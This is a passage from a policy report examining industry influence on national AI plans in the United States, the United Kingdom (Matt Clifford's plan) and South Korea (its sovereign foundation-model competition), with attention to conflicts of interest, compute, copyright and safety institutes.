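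The waivers show that the White House knew about the conflict and accepted it. The legal test depended on the size of the stakes, but the filings omitted that size, so outsiders could not use them to check the White House's judgement. No one has shown that an investment changed any part of the Action Plan.

### Four sets of requests

The White House invited comments on the plan before writing it, so companies' requests can be compared with what they got. The table covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a public-interest group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law.

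| Issue | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | ARI | Action Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws | Preemption for firms that join a voluntary federal partnership | Preemption of state rules on frontier AI | No request | Not on its list | Agencies may limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules; no preemption |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | Keep data available for "fair learning" | No request | Not on its list | Nothing |
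| Permits | Special zones and exemptions from environmental review | Reforms to meet energy demand | Faster reviews and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Not on its list | Exemptions from review, faster permits, federal land |
| Chip exports | Keep the three tiers, but put more countries in the top one and drop the caps | Controls that leave room for sales abroad | Block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and tighten limits elsewhere | Stronger controls | Export packages for allies, location checks on chips, new controls on chipmaking parts |
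| Model testing | Voluntary testing, with protection from liability | Existing rules, and no liability for customers' misuse | Federal tests for security risks, and a legal duty if the evidence supports one | Federal tests for security risks | Federal tests in partnership with developers; no duty |

ARI's column comes from MacKenzie, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, in which the group listed its proposals that appear in the plan. ARI published the list after the plan's release, and it would leave out requests that the White House ignored, so ARI's score can't be compared with the others.

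The three companies made 13 requests on these issues. By a fairly generous count, the White House met six in full. These were all three companies' requests on permits, Google's on exports, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's on testing. It met five in part. OpenAI and Google got pressure on the states instead of preemption. Anthropic got stricter enforcement of chip controls but no ban on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. OpenAI got the promotion of American exports but not its revised system of tiers. Google got a review of Federal Trade Commission cases whose theories of liability might burden AI, which was much less than the protection it had requested. The White House met neither of the two requests on copyright.

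The companies agreed most about permits, since they all wanted to build, and disagreed most about chips. Buyers in middle-tier countries could then order fewer than 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million worth, without review. Anthropic (2025) wanted to lower that threshold, while OpenAI wanted to move most of those countries to the top tier. OpenAI called testing "purely voluntary", while Anthropic thought developers should eventually have to test their models if the evidence of danger was strong enough. Meta went further than OpenAI on copyright and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted works is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

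### Why a match doesn't prove authorship

Several groups linked the same clauses in the plan to their own recommendations, though at most one of them can have proposed each idea first, and perhaps none did. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. ARI listed export controls, biosecurity, interpretability research and security testing among its own contributions. A researcher at the Center for a New American Security noted that testing Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda mirrored advice the centre had submitted in March. The House Science Committee (2026) found that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier report from Congress also matched the plan.

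Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, declared an energy emergency in January and set up an energy council in February, all before the companies submitted their comments in March. Companies read those orders and wrote their submissions to suit them. OpenAI quoted Trump at the top of its letter and said it supported financing ideas "already proposed by this Administration". On permits, the White House may therefore have influenced the companies more than they influenced it.

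The plan did not address training on copyrighted work, although OpenAI had asked for the right to do it and warned that the race with China was "effectively over" without it. OpenAI's lobbyists would probably have included the subject if they had been writing the plan. At the launch, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learn from, but his remark changed no law and left the question to the courts.

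Stronger evidence of influence would be a clause that suits a particular firm and has no other obvious explanation. The section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, suits Krishnan's former firm, which had campaigned against restrictions on such models and invests in companies that build on them. But the White House also had good reason to want an American alternative to the strong open model that DeepSeek had released in January. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who did not share the firm's stake, agreed that this was the right priority.

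State laws are a stronger candidate for company influence, since few people outside the industry wanted less regulation by the states. Weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Withers's colleague Vivek Chilukuri thought the plan's funding clause could have a similar effect without Congress, depending on how broadly officials define "AI-related" money. That December, Trump went further and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This is the clearest case of officials pursuing something that companies had requested and elected lawmakers had just refused. However, Sacks and Krishnan had supported preemption out of conviction, and the companies were divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban.

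### Safety in the plan

Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* called the plan a "reckless blueprint" that put corporate profits above safety. The consumer group overstated two points. It blamed the plan for revoking Biden's AI order, which Trump had done six months earlier, and it wrote that states would have to scrap their consumer protections to get federal money. Under the plan, agencies with discretionary AI funds are to consider a state's rules and limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective, and the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

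The safety provisions are better than a plan subtitled as a race would lead one to expect. The White House admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed:

- a research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on interpretability, on keeping AI systems under control, and on making them resist inputs designed to fool them
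- tests of frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- recruitment of leading AI researchers into federal agencies, so that the government can run such tests itself
- a centre where operators of critical infrastructure share information about AI security threats, and plans for responding when AI systems fail

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would lead the tests. CAISI was the renamed AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic had asked the government to preserve and OpenAI had asked it to "reimagine". Researchers at LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, said they were particularly excited about the sections on testing and interpretability.

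Most of these provisions have no funding, deadline or legal force. Developers take part in the tests by choice, and no one has to publish the results or act on them. Anthropic objected to the lack of transparency standards for companies that develop frontier models. The White House told the federal standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, which many companies use voluntarily.

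The plan's strictest safety requirement concerns biosecurity, and it applies to laboratories that buy DNA rather than to the companies that build AI models. AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but that person would still need to obtain its genetic material, usually by ordering synthetic DNA. The White House proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It wanted to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary attestation, and to give suppliers a way to share data about suspicious buyers so that someone turned away by one company can't simply go to another.

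## Matt Clifford and the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan

The technology investor Matt Clifford is the only named author of Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and he wrote parts of it in the first person. Three officials signed the White House's AI Action Plan, which was published six months later.

Britain had turned to a company leader before. In 2017 the government commissioned a review of the AI industry from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech. They made 18 recommendations that October, mostly on skills, data and research. The government responded in April 2018 with an AI Sector Deal worth about £1 billion in public and private money. It also set up an Office for AI, an AI Council of outside advisers and new centres for training PhD students. By then Pesenti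 had left to run AI at Facebook.

### The commission

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that recruits aspiring technology founders and takes a stake in their companies. According to The Stack, he joined the previous, Conservative government in August 2023 as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) describes him as instrumental in establishing the AI Safety Institute. The investor Ian Hogarth chaired the institute. Since 2022 Clifford had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money.

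Labour won the general election in July 2024, and within days the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Clifford to write an AI plan. Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

The plan doesn't list the people Clifford consulted, though TechRepublic reported that he discussed it with venture capital firms. The footnotes cite unnamed "business leader interviews" from August 2024 for the claims that AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI cuts the time needed to finish professional documents by 20–80%. The estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a consultancy's study of Google's impact in Britain. Clifford also cited official statistics, academic work and the department's internal estimates, so officials supplied some of the material.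 But readers can't check the productivity figures from the interviews, which support the case for the whole second part of the plan.

### Clifford's interests

Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies, and Clifford had dozens more holdings in his own name, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. The news site obtained the list through a freedom of information request after the department refused to publish it in full.

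DSIT did keep a public register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), which it first published on 10 October 2024, about three months after commissioning him. On the same day, DSIT's *Response* (2024) partially answered a separate request about his shares in Faculty, a British AI company that works for the government. He had sold those shares by late February 2025, about six weeks after the plan came out.

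The register named Entrepreneur First but not the companies in its portfolio. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the register also omitted Clifford's role at an AI investment fund run by Hakluyt, an advisory firm. The department replied that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". If so, he followed the procedure, and officials decided which interests to publish. The code of conduct for such appointees asks them to declare publicly any private interest that others might perceive as a conflict.

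Feryal Clark, a minister, told Parliament in January 2025 that Clifford had agreed "a series of mitigations" with the department's most senior civil servant (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford*, 2025). This was better than the case of Eric Schmidt, whose disclosure the US government withheld entirely, but outsiders still could not compare Clifford's portfolio with his advice.

That comparison matters because several of Clifford's recommendations suit an investor in start-ups. He wanted the government to pay start-ups for each round of a tender they get through, make visas easier to get for graduates of leading AI universities, recruit promising founders from abroad and buy stakes in young companies. These policies are defensible, and nobody has shown that an Entrepreneur First company gained from them. But a start-up investor was likely to see a shortage of support for start-ups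 as one of the main problems.

When the plan came out, Clifford became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post filled by direct appointment. He left at the end of July 2025 to spend more time with a sick family member, according to Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*, and remained chair of Entrepreneur First and ARIA.

The question of a conflict of interest arose again in September 2026, when Clifford took a job at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute he helped to found is supposed to test. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised a concern about his holding that job while chairing ARIA, a public research agency. He resigned from ARIA within days, saying he didn't want the new role to become "a distraction", but Onwurah said questions remained (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford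 resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)).

### Fifty recommendations

The government replied to the plan on the day it was published, in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). It agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations, partly agreed with two and referred one to a consultation.

| Group | Numbers | Main requests | Government's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
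| Infrastructure | 1–6 | Twenty times more public compute by 2030, AI growth zones | Agreed |
| Data | 7–13 | At least five valuable public data sets for AI developers, a British media collection cleared for training | Agreed, but only partly on the media collection |
| Talent | 14–22 | Tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, scholarships, headhunting, visas | Agreed, but only partly on visas |
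| Regulation and safety | 23–30 | Support for the AI Safety Institute, copyright reform, regulators that promote innovation | Agreed, except for a consultation on copyright |
| AI in government | 31–42 | Try many small pilots, then expand those that work | Agreed |
| Links with business | 43–46 | Government as a demanding customer, shared guidance | Agreed |
| Adoption by companies | 47–49 | Sector champions, help for small firms | Agreed |
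| National AI companies | 50 | A new unit, UK Sovereign AI | Agreed |

Officials sometimes agreed to recommendations without committing to much. The plan recommended that the government "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem", and officials replied that the department would procure smartly from the AI ecosystem.

In January 2026 the government announced in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. This is the government's own assessment, and many of the commitments were only to explore an idea or publish a paper. Some results are more concrete. AI now helps doctors read a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. In June 2026 the government also published plans by eight sector champions for spreading AI in their industries.

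Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle and signed the progress report, was less positive after she left office. In *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), she argued that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that "this has not been the case so far".

### The compute target and the machines

Clifford divided the country's compute into sovereign compute, which the state owns or allocates; private data centres in Britain; and foreign capacity that Britain can use through agreements with allies. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. Its core is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives computing time to researchers and small firms, much as the US pilot does.

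He wanted the AIRR to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. His footnotes contain the reasoning:

1. The computing that AI needs grows about fourfold a year.
2. By 2030 each pound spent on chips should buy eight times as much computing as in early 2025.
3. Twenty times the capacity would therefore cost much less than twenty times the money. If the state bought everything at 2030 prices, it would cost about two and a half times as much.

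At fourfold a year, computing needs grow about a thousandfold in five years, so the target of a twentyfold expansion covers only a little more than two years of growth. Clifford wrote that Britain must "run to stand still", but on his own numbers the AIRR would fall well behind the frontier. It could still train several models a year, as he hoped, but they would be small next to those of the leading companies.

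The AIRR began with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and fills a room about half the size of a tennis court, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). It officially started in July 2025. Ministers present it as progress towards the twentyfold goal, although the Conservative government funded it in 2023 and the January 2025 response already counted it as part of the existing resource. Almost all of the growth Clifford asked for is therefore still to come.

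Capacity at Cambridge was next due to increase sixfold by spring 2026. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) still described two clusters in late April, and Salmon named the same two in November. This evidence is thin, but it suggests the expansion was late. As other countries kept building, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

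The funding for compute is more certain than the machines themselves. The government has promised £2 billion, including more than £1 billion for the AIRR and £750 million for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. It has also set aside up to £250 million to rent cloud capacity, so Britain, like the United States, is using both owned and rented machines.

According to Salmon's summary of the official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, researchers from 43 universities have used the two existing machines for 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Because users were reporting on a free service, this figure probably overstates the benefits. The evaluators also found that demand was beginning to reach the machines' capacity.

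In a companion study, another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated British demand for AI compute at 33–40 billion Nvidia H100 chip-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can supply about 48 million hours a year running nonstop, or roughly 0.1% of present demand. Twenty such machines would supply a slightly smaller share of demand in 2031. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute, but that can't be a share of the same total, and it comes from a survey that over-represents users of those facilities. Public compute on this scale can support university science and a few start-ups, but it can't make the economy independent of commercial providers.

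### Growth zones and national companies

Most of the compute in Clifford's plan would therefore be private, and AI growth zones are his main way to attract it. Data-centre developers in these zones get faster planning approval and help with power connections. He suggested a pilot at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and the government named it the first zone on the same day. The zone was to start at 100 megawatts and grow to 500.

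A year later there were five zones, two of them in Wales and one in Scotland. The government credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Much of this must have been only pledged, because the government also listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

Electricity is the main obstacle. A British start-up plans to house the country's biggest AI supercomputer in a data centre of 50 megawatts, and later 90. The site may not get enough power until the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). OpenAI had already paused Stargate UK, partly over energy costs.

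Clifford's last and most ambitious recommendation was that the state should behave more like Japan's industry ministry in the 1960s and help to create "national champions". He thought the leading companies were so far ahead that the market alone would not pay for a British challenger. His proposed unit, UK Sovereign AI, would invest in companies and offer them compute, public data, recruits, and contacts in the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies govern their AI.

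When the government accepted the idea, it listed compute, data, recruits and security contacts among the unit's tasks, but not investment. By January 2026 investment had become central, with up to £500 million behind it. The Treasury added £60 million that October. The unit's chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, and Clifford, who proposed the unit, is also an investor. As with Sacks, their relevant experience comes with private stakes, so the unit should publish its leaders' interests in more detail than the department published Clifford's.

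The argument for domestic suppliers grew stronger in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. Olson thinks Britain's modest aim, AI good enough to fall back on if an American model becomes unavailable, may be more feasible than building a rival to OpenAI.

### Copyright and data

The sharpest public dispute over the plan was about one sentence, in which Clifford asked the government to reform the rules on text and data mining (the automated copying of works to analyse them) so that they were "at least as competitive as the EU". EU law lets AI developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. British law gives commercial developers no such right.

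The government had opened a consultation in December 2024, a month before the plan came out, in which it preferred an opt-out system. Ministers may have been following Clifford's draft or may already have agreed with him.

Clifford argued that uncertainty over the law was holding back both AI and the creative industries, and that an opt-out leaves owners in control. Writers, musicians and film-makers answered that nobody can opt out of copying they don't know about, and that the change would take away something they could otherwise sell. They also objected to Clifford's role as adviser. The film director Beeban Kidron, who sits in the House of Lords, said that "if you only listen to those who stand to benefit" from a policy, you will hear that it is a great idea. Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes her and another critic, who found it "puzzling" that Clifford had run the safety summit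 and then written the strategy.

In spring 2025 the Lords voted repeatedly for Kidron's proposal to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had used, and the government's majority in the Commons removed it each time. The Commons culture committee also asked ministers to drop the opt-out and require licences. The government replied that it wanted a regime that supported both sides. The progress report published a year after the plan mentioned no change to the law on text and data mining.

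Clifford's other proposal in this area fared better because it involved payment. He had proposed a collection of British cultural material, cleared for AI training, that the country could license abroad. The government turned this into the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where owners can sell access to digitised works. Twelve institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, joined the pilot.

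The government gave more than £100 million to a National Data Library for public data. With the medical charity Wellcome, it also committed up to £600 million to a single secure access point for health records. Clifford had advised ministers to weigh privacy, ethics and public trust when choosing which data to open. He also advised them to work out what the data is worth before giving companies access, which a company hoping for free data would not suggest.

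### Safety, and the institute's new name

Clifford is an example of someone from industry who takes AI safety seriously. He helped organise the first international summit on the risks of frontier AI and create the first state institute for testing frontier models. In the plan, he asked the government to keep funding the institute's work on testing, basic safety research and society's resilience to AI. He also wanted more grants for safety research, and tools to check whether AI products do what their makers claim.

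He was much less interested in obligations for companies. He called Britain's light regulation "a source of strength" and wanted every regulator to publish each year how it had helped AI innovation. In case that failed, he suggested a central body that could let companies trial products outside the normal rules, with the state taking on the liability. He asked ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, and said any rules should above all preserve the institute's collaboration with the companies.

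There is a good argument for that priority. The institute had no legal right to see a model, so its tests depended on companies' goodwill, and a badly designed law could have ended the tests. But a voluntary arrangement lets the company being tested decide how much the testers see, whereas a law could have given the institute a right of access.

Clifford argued for speed on the grounds that the risks of investing too little in AI were much greater than the risks of investing too much. He was comparing economic risks. He did not weigh the possibility that faster development might itself be dangerous, although that was the subject of the summit he had helped to run.

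The government initially went further than Clifford had asked. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In its response to the plan, the government said it would consult on such a law and put the institute on a statutory footing. Even so, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) judged the government's approach to be "heavily in favour" of AI's opportunities.

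A month later, on 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons development, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, objected to the exclusion of bias, which already affects people when employers or public services use AI. Clifford's plan had used the old name throughout, and there is no published evidence that he asked for the change.

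The institute's remit narrowed when it was renamed, but the institute did not shrink. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. It had also published a study of how AI persuades people and set up an international fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Since the plan came out, the government has announced £360 million for the institute, compared with £560 million for the fund that invests in AI companies.

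Binding rules have made the least progress. The elected government promised more on them than the investor had recommended, then failed to deliver it. Its report on the plan's first year mentions neither the proposed law nor the statutory footing. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, put AI strategy under a taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, and moved the institute into his own office, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The move gives the institute no authority over companies.

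The latest safety funding also brings the companies closer to government. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million in October 2026 for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are nominally worth up to twice the public contribution, though the companies set the prices. Anthropic had hired Clifford the month before, but there is no evidence that he had any part in the arrangement.

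## AI executives in South Korea's government

Within weeks of taking office in June 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chose two company AI chiefs for full-time jobs running policy. He made Ha Jung-woo his senior secretary for AI and nominated Bae Kyung-hoon as science minister. Ha had run the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, and Bae had led the AI research institute of the electronics group LG. Both companies then competed for state support in a programme run by Bae's ministry.

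### The posts and who holds them

| Post | Powers | Holder in 2025 | Holder in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning | Advises the president and coordinates ministries on AI, science, population and climate | Ha Jung-woo | Lee Hae-min, formerly of Google |
| Minister of science and ICT | Runs the national model programme, state-owned chips and research funding, and enforces the AI law | Bae Kyung-hoon | Bae, who is now also a deputy prime minister |
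| Standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy | Prepares long-term strategy with industry and academia | Lim Mun-yeong | Ha Jung-woo |

Ha resigned in April 2026 to run for parliament in a Busan by-election, which he lost in June. His old post stayed empty until 30 August, when the president gave it to Lee Hae-min, an opposition-party lawmaker who had spent years at Google. The president also named Ha to the strategy council that day. Ha was still on the council in late November, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (2026). On 2 November a former Samsung Electronics executive, Lee Ji-su, replaced an academic as the president's AI policy secretary. The news site iNews24 noted that people from companies now held all the presidential office's AI policy posts.

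Ha, the senior secretary, has more influence than spending power. He chaired a council of chief AI officers, one of vice-ministerial rank from each ministry, which discussed the draft of the national AI strategy. The government's AI action plan, published in February 2026, describes about 100 meetings over three months, eight subcommittees and an overnight debate, so Ha was one of many contributors to the text. The plan covers 12 areas, including compute, AI models, looser regulation and defence. Bae controls the larger budget, and his ministry chooses which companies receive chips.

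### What "sovereign AI" means

Ha was the better-known campaigner of the two. *하정우, 국가AI전략위로* (Jang, 2026) associates him with sovereign AI, the idea that a country should have AI it controls. Naver had a commercial interest in the idea. In *HyperCLOVA X*, a series on the European Commission's Futurium website, Naver defines sovereign AI as infrastructure and models that a country or company can fully own and control, and presents its HyperCLOVA X as South Korea's leading example. At LG, Bae worked mainly on building models. His institute developed the EXAONE family and released several versions for download.

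Nvidia has promoted the term "sovereign AI" worldwide, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments that every country needs to produce its own AI. Nearly all of them would use Nvidia's chips to do so. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that more than 260,000 of its chips would go to the South Korean government and companies, including Naver.

The brief American export control on Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the case for this policy in South Korea, as it did in Britain. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha cited it on his first working day back and warned that such controls could return at any time. But developing the next version of a Korean model trained on Nvidia chips still depends on American export policy. This kind of sovereign AI protects a country more against losing access to a model than against losing access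 to chips.

The plan for a national model also began before either man took office. In February 2025, under the previous president, officials announced that they would pick a team of Korean companies to build a world-class language model. In Seo (2026), *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"*, Bae says that the evaluation method was about a year and a half old in August 2026, which dates it to before his appointment. Ha and Bae expanded and ran a programme that South Korea would probably have had without them.

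### How the model programme works

The government launched the Independent AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other developers adapt for particular uses. The project's target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry also wanted to reduce the country's technological, cultural, economic and security dependence on foreign AI, according to MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026).

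The programme is a knockout competition:

1. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, the phone company SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a subsidiary of a games company.
2. The state supplied chips, training data and help with recruiting researchers, with an initial budget of about 200 billion won (about $150 million).
3. In return, each team had to train its own model from scratch and let other companies use it commercially.
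4. The ministry would score the teams roughly every six months and remove one each time.
5. The last two would win another year of support in 2027 to bring their models up to world standard.

South Korea's programme is much closer to the "horse race" that Robin Li proposed to China in 2015 than anything the Chinese government did. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the state rents chips from Naver Cloud and SK Telecom for the teams to use. This is awkward for a race, because both companies are also competitors and could earn money from the programme after losing.

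| Part of the score | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks (40 points) | 20 for common international tests, 10 for a state agency's tests, 10 for targets specific to each team | 25 for an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 15 for the state agency's tests |
| Experts (35 points) | Ten outside specialists | Ten outside specialists |
| Users (25 points) | 49 AI professionals | 49 AI professionals (15 points) and 185 members of the public (10 points) |

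The ministry based part of the first-round score on target models that the teams had helped choose, so a team could raise its score by choosing cautiously. LG and Upstage both got full marks on that part, which the ministry dropped from the second round.

Safety was one of seven areas in the state agency's second-round tests. If the agency weighted the areas equally, safety accounted for about 2 of the 100 points.

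### The first round

In January 2026 the ministry removed two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, although it had expected to remove only one. NC AI missed a benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud met the performance requirements but failed the test of independence because its model's video and audio encoders used weights from an existing open model. These encoders turn images and sound into a form the model can process.

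According to the ministry's explanation in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, teams could use outside open-source components if they reset the weights and trained them themselves, but Naver had left the weights frozen. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry said the reply came too late to count. It also promised more specific rules for the next round, which suggests that the original rule was unclear.

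LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry reopened the empty fourth place to all applicants. Naver accepted its elimination and declined to reapply, and the start-up Motif Technologies took the place.

### The second round

Motif had the least time, but its model scored highest on the independent Artificial Analysis index. Seo reported scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry eliminated Motif five days later.

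A team could lead the benchmarks and still finish behind a rival overall. Ahn (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* that first and fourth place were 4.0 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 points apart in expert scores and 5.0 points apart in user scores. The benchmark leader could therefore gain at most 4.0 points on any rival from benchmarks and lose up to 7.4 points from the expert and user scores. The ministry's vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had done badly on usability.

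Bae's ministry had raised the weight of usability in the experts' scoring from 10 points to 15 after the first round. It said all the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. Motif appealed, but the competition still had three teams at the end of September.

The ministry withheld even the names of the category winners until 20 August, when it published them after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists LG as first with the experts and the public, and SK Telecom as first with professional users and on the state agency's tests. The ministry still didn't release total scores, arguing that a low rank could damage a company's reputation. That is a fair concern for a start-up looking for customers, but without the scores, outsiders can't check how close LG came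 to elimination.

### The third round and a second programme

A week after the second round, Bae said that the assessment method might no longer suit a field that changes every few months. On 31 August, Ha called for a review of whether the project still served its purpose. By late September the ministry was reportedly considering a separate company to build a frontier model, and reporters asked whether the third round would happen. Bae answered on Facebook that it would, and that the country should pursue frontier AI at the same time. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote, "What was lacking was our strategy," in a post quoted in Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

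The government decided to continue its sovereign model project and also start a new frontier programme. The sovereign model project's third round has begun, with two finalists due in February 2027 instead of at the end of 2026, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). Its focus will shift to models for particular industries. The frontier programme should start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), more than 20 times the first project's initial budget. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The state will invest the money as equity, and companies must match it.

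The promised prize has therefore lost much of its value. Winners of the first project will still get support in 2027, but the contest's purpose, trying to build the country's best model, has moved to the second programme. An industry official told Nam that any frontier programme should build on the existing one because companies had already committed so much to it.

Academics have suggested several changes to the scoring. In Seo (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposes capping an outside index at 20–30% of the score, so that public money doesn't go toward climbing a foreign leaderboard. The second round was already within that limit, at 25%. He also wants the ministry to measure usability with reproducible figures such as response time and running cost instead of users' impressions, which would have made Motif's elimination easier to defend.

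### Did the officials favour their old companies?

The first round eliminated Naver, Ha's former employer, and ranked the other official's former employer first. If Ha tried to protect Naver, he failed. The rule that eliminated Naver came from a principle he had promoted there, that a sovereign model must be entirely the owner's own.

Bae is the more important case because his ministry ran the competition, and Naver's defeat doesn't show whether he helped LG. Several facts count against favouritism in the first round. The ministry, a state IT agency and the five teams set the criteria together, according to Digital Today. Outside specialists and users did the judging. LG also led the benchmarks, which involved no subjective scoring, so it would very likely have advanced whoever was minister.

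The second round is harder to judge. LG came last on the independent index but did best with the ten experts and the public. If the index alone had decided the round, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. These results could mean that the ministry tilted the rules towards LG, or that LG built a more useful model that does less well on hard coding and science tests. Publishing the four totals, the experts' individual scores and the date of each rule change would make it much easier to tell which.

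South Korean law has stronger rules on conflicts of interest than those that applied to Eric Schmidt or David Sacks. Senior officials must declare their assets publicly. If their shares are worth more than 30 million won (about $22,000) in total, they must sell them or put them in a blind trust, unless a review committee finds the shares unrelated to their work. Under a separate law in force since 2022, a company that an official left within the past two years counts as a private interest, which the official must report before asking to step aside from certain decisions that affect the company. Bae moved to the ministry straight from LG, so this rule appears to cover the first two rounds.

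The ministry's account doesn't make clear how Bae applied it. Reporters at the January briefing asked about encoders, appeals and favouritism towards the companies that might get the spare place, but nobody asked whether the minister had stepped aside. The vice minister, who announced the results of both rounds, didn't mention it either.

Losing the contest did Naver little harm. In July 2026, during President Lee's visit to San Francisco, Naver, Nvidia and the investor Brookfield announced that they would expand a "sovereign AI factory" from 55 to 200 megawatts. On 3 September, a consortium led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom for a government contract to build a cybersecurity model. Ha had returned to government only four days earlier, too late to have had much effect on the award. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026)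 lists two LG companies among the winning consortium's 32 members.

A conflict of interest can also affect which policies a government chooses. Ha and Bae came from two of the few Korean companies able to build large models, and the state then spent heavily on such companies. All five teams gained from that choice, whichever won. The money could instead have paid for using foreign open models in hospitals and factories, or for university research. No one can tell from the scores whether two officials from hospitals or universities would have spent it differently.

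### The AI Basic Act

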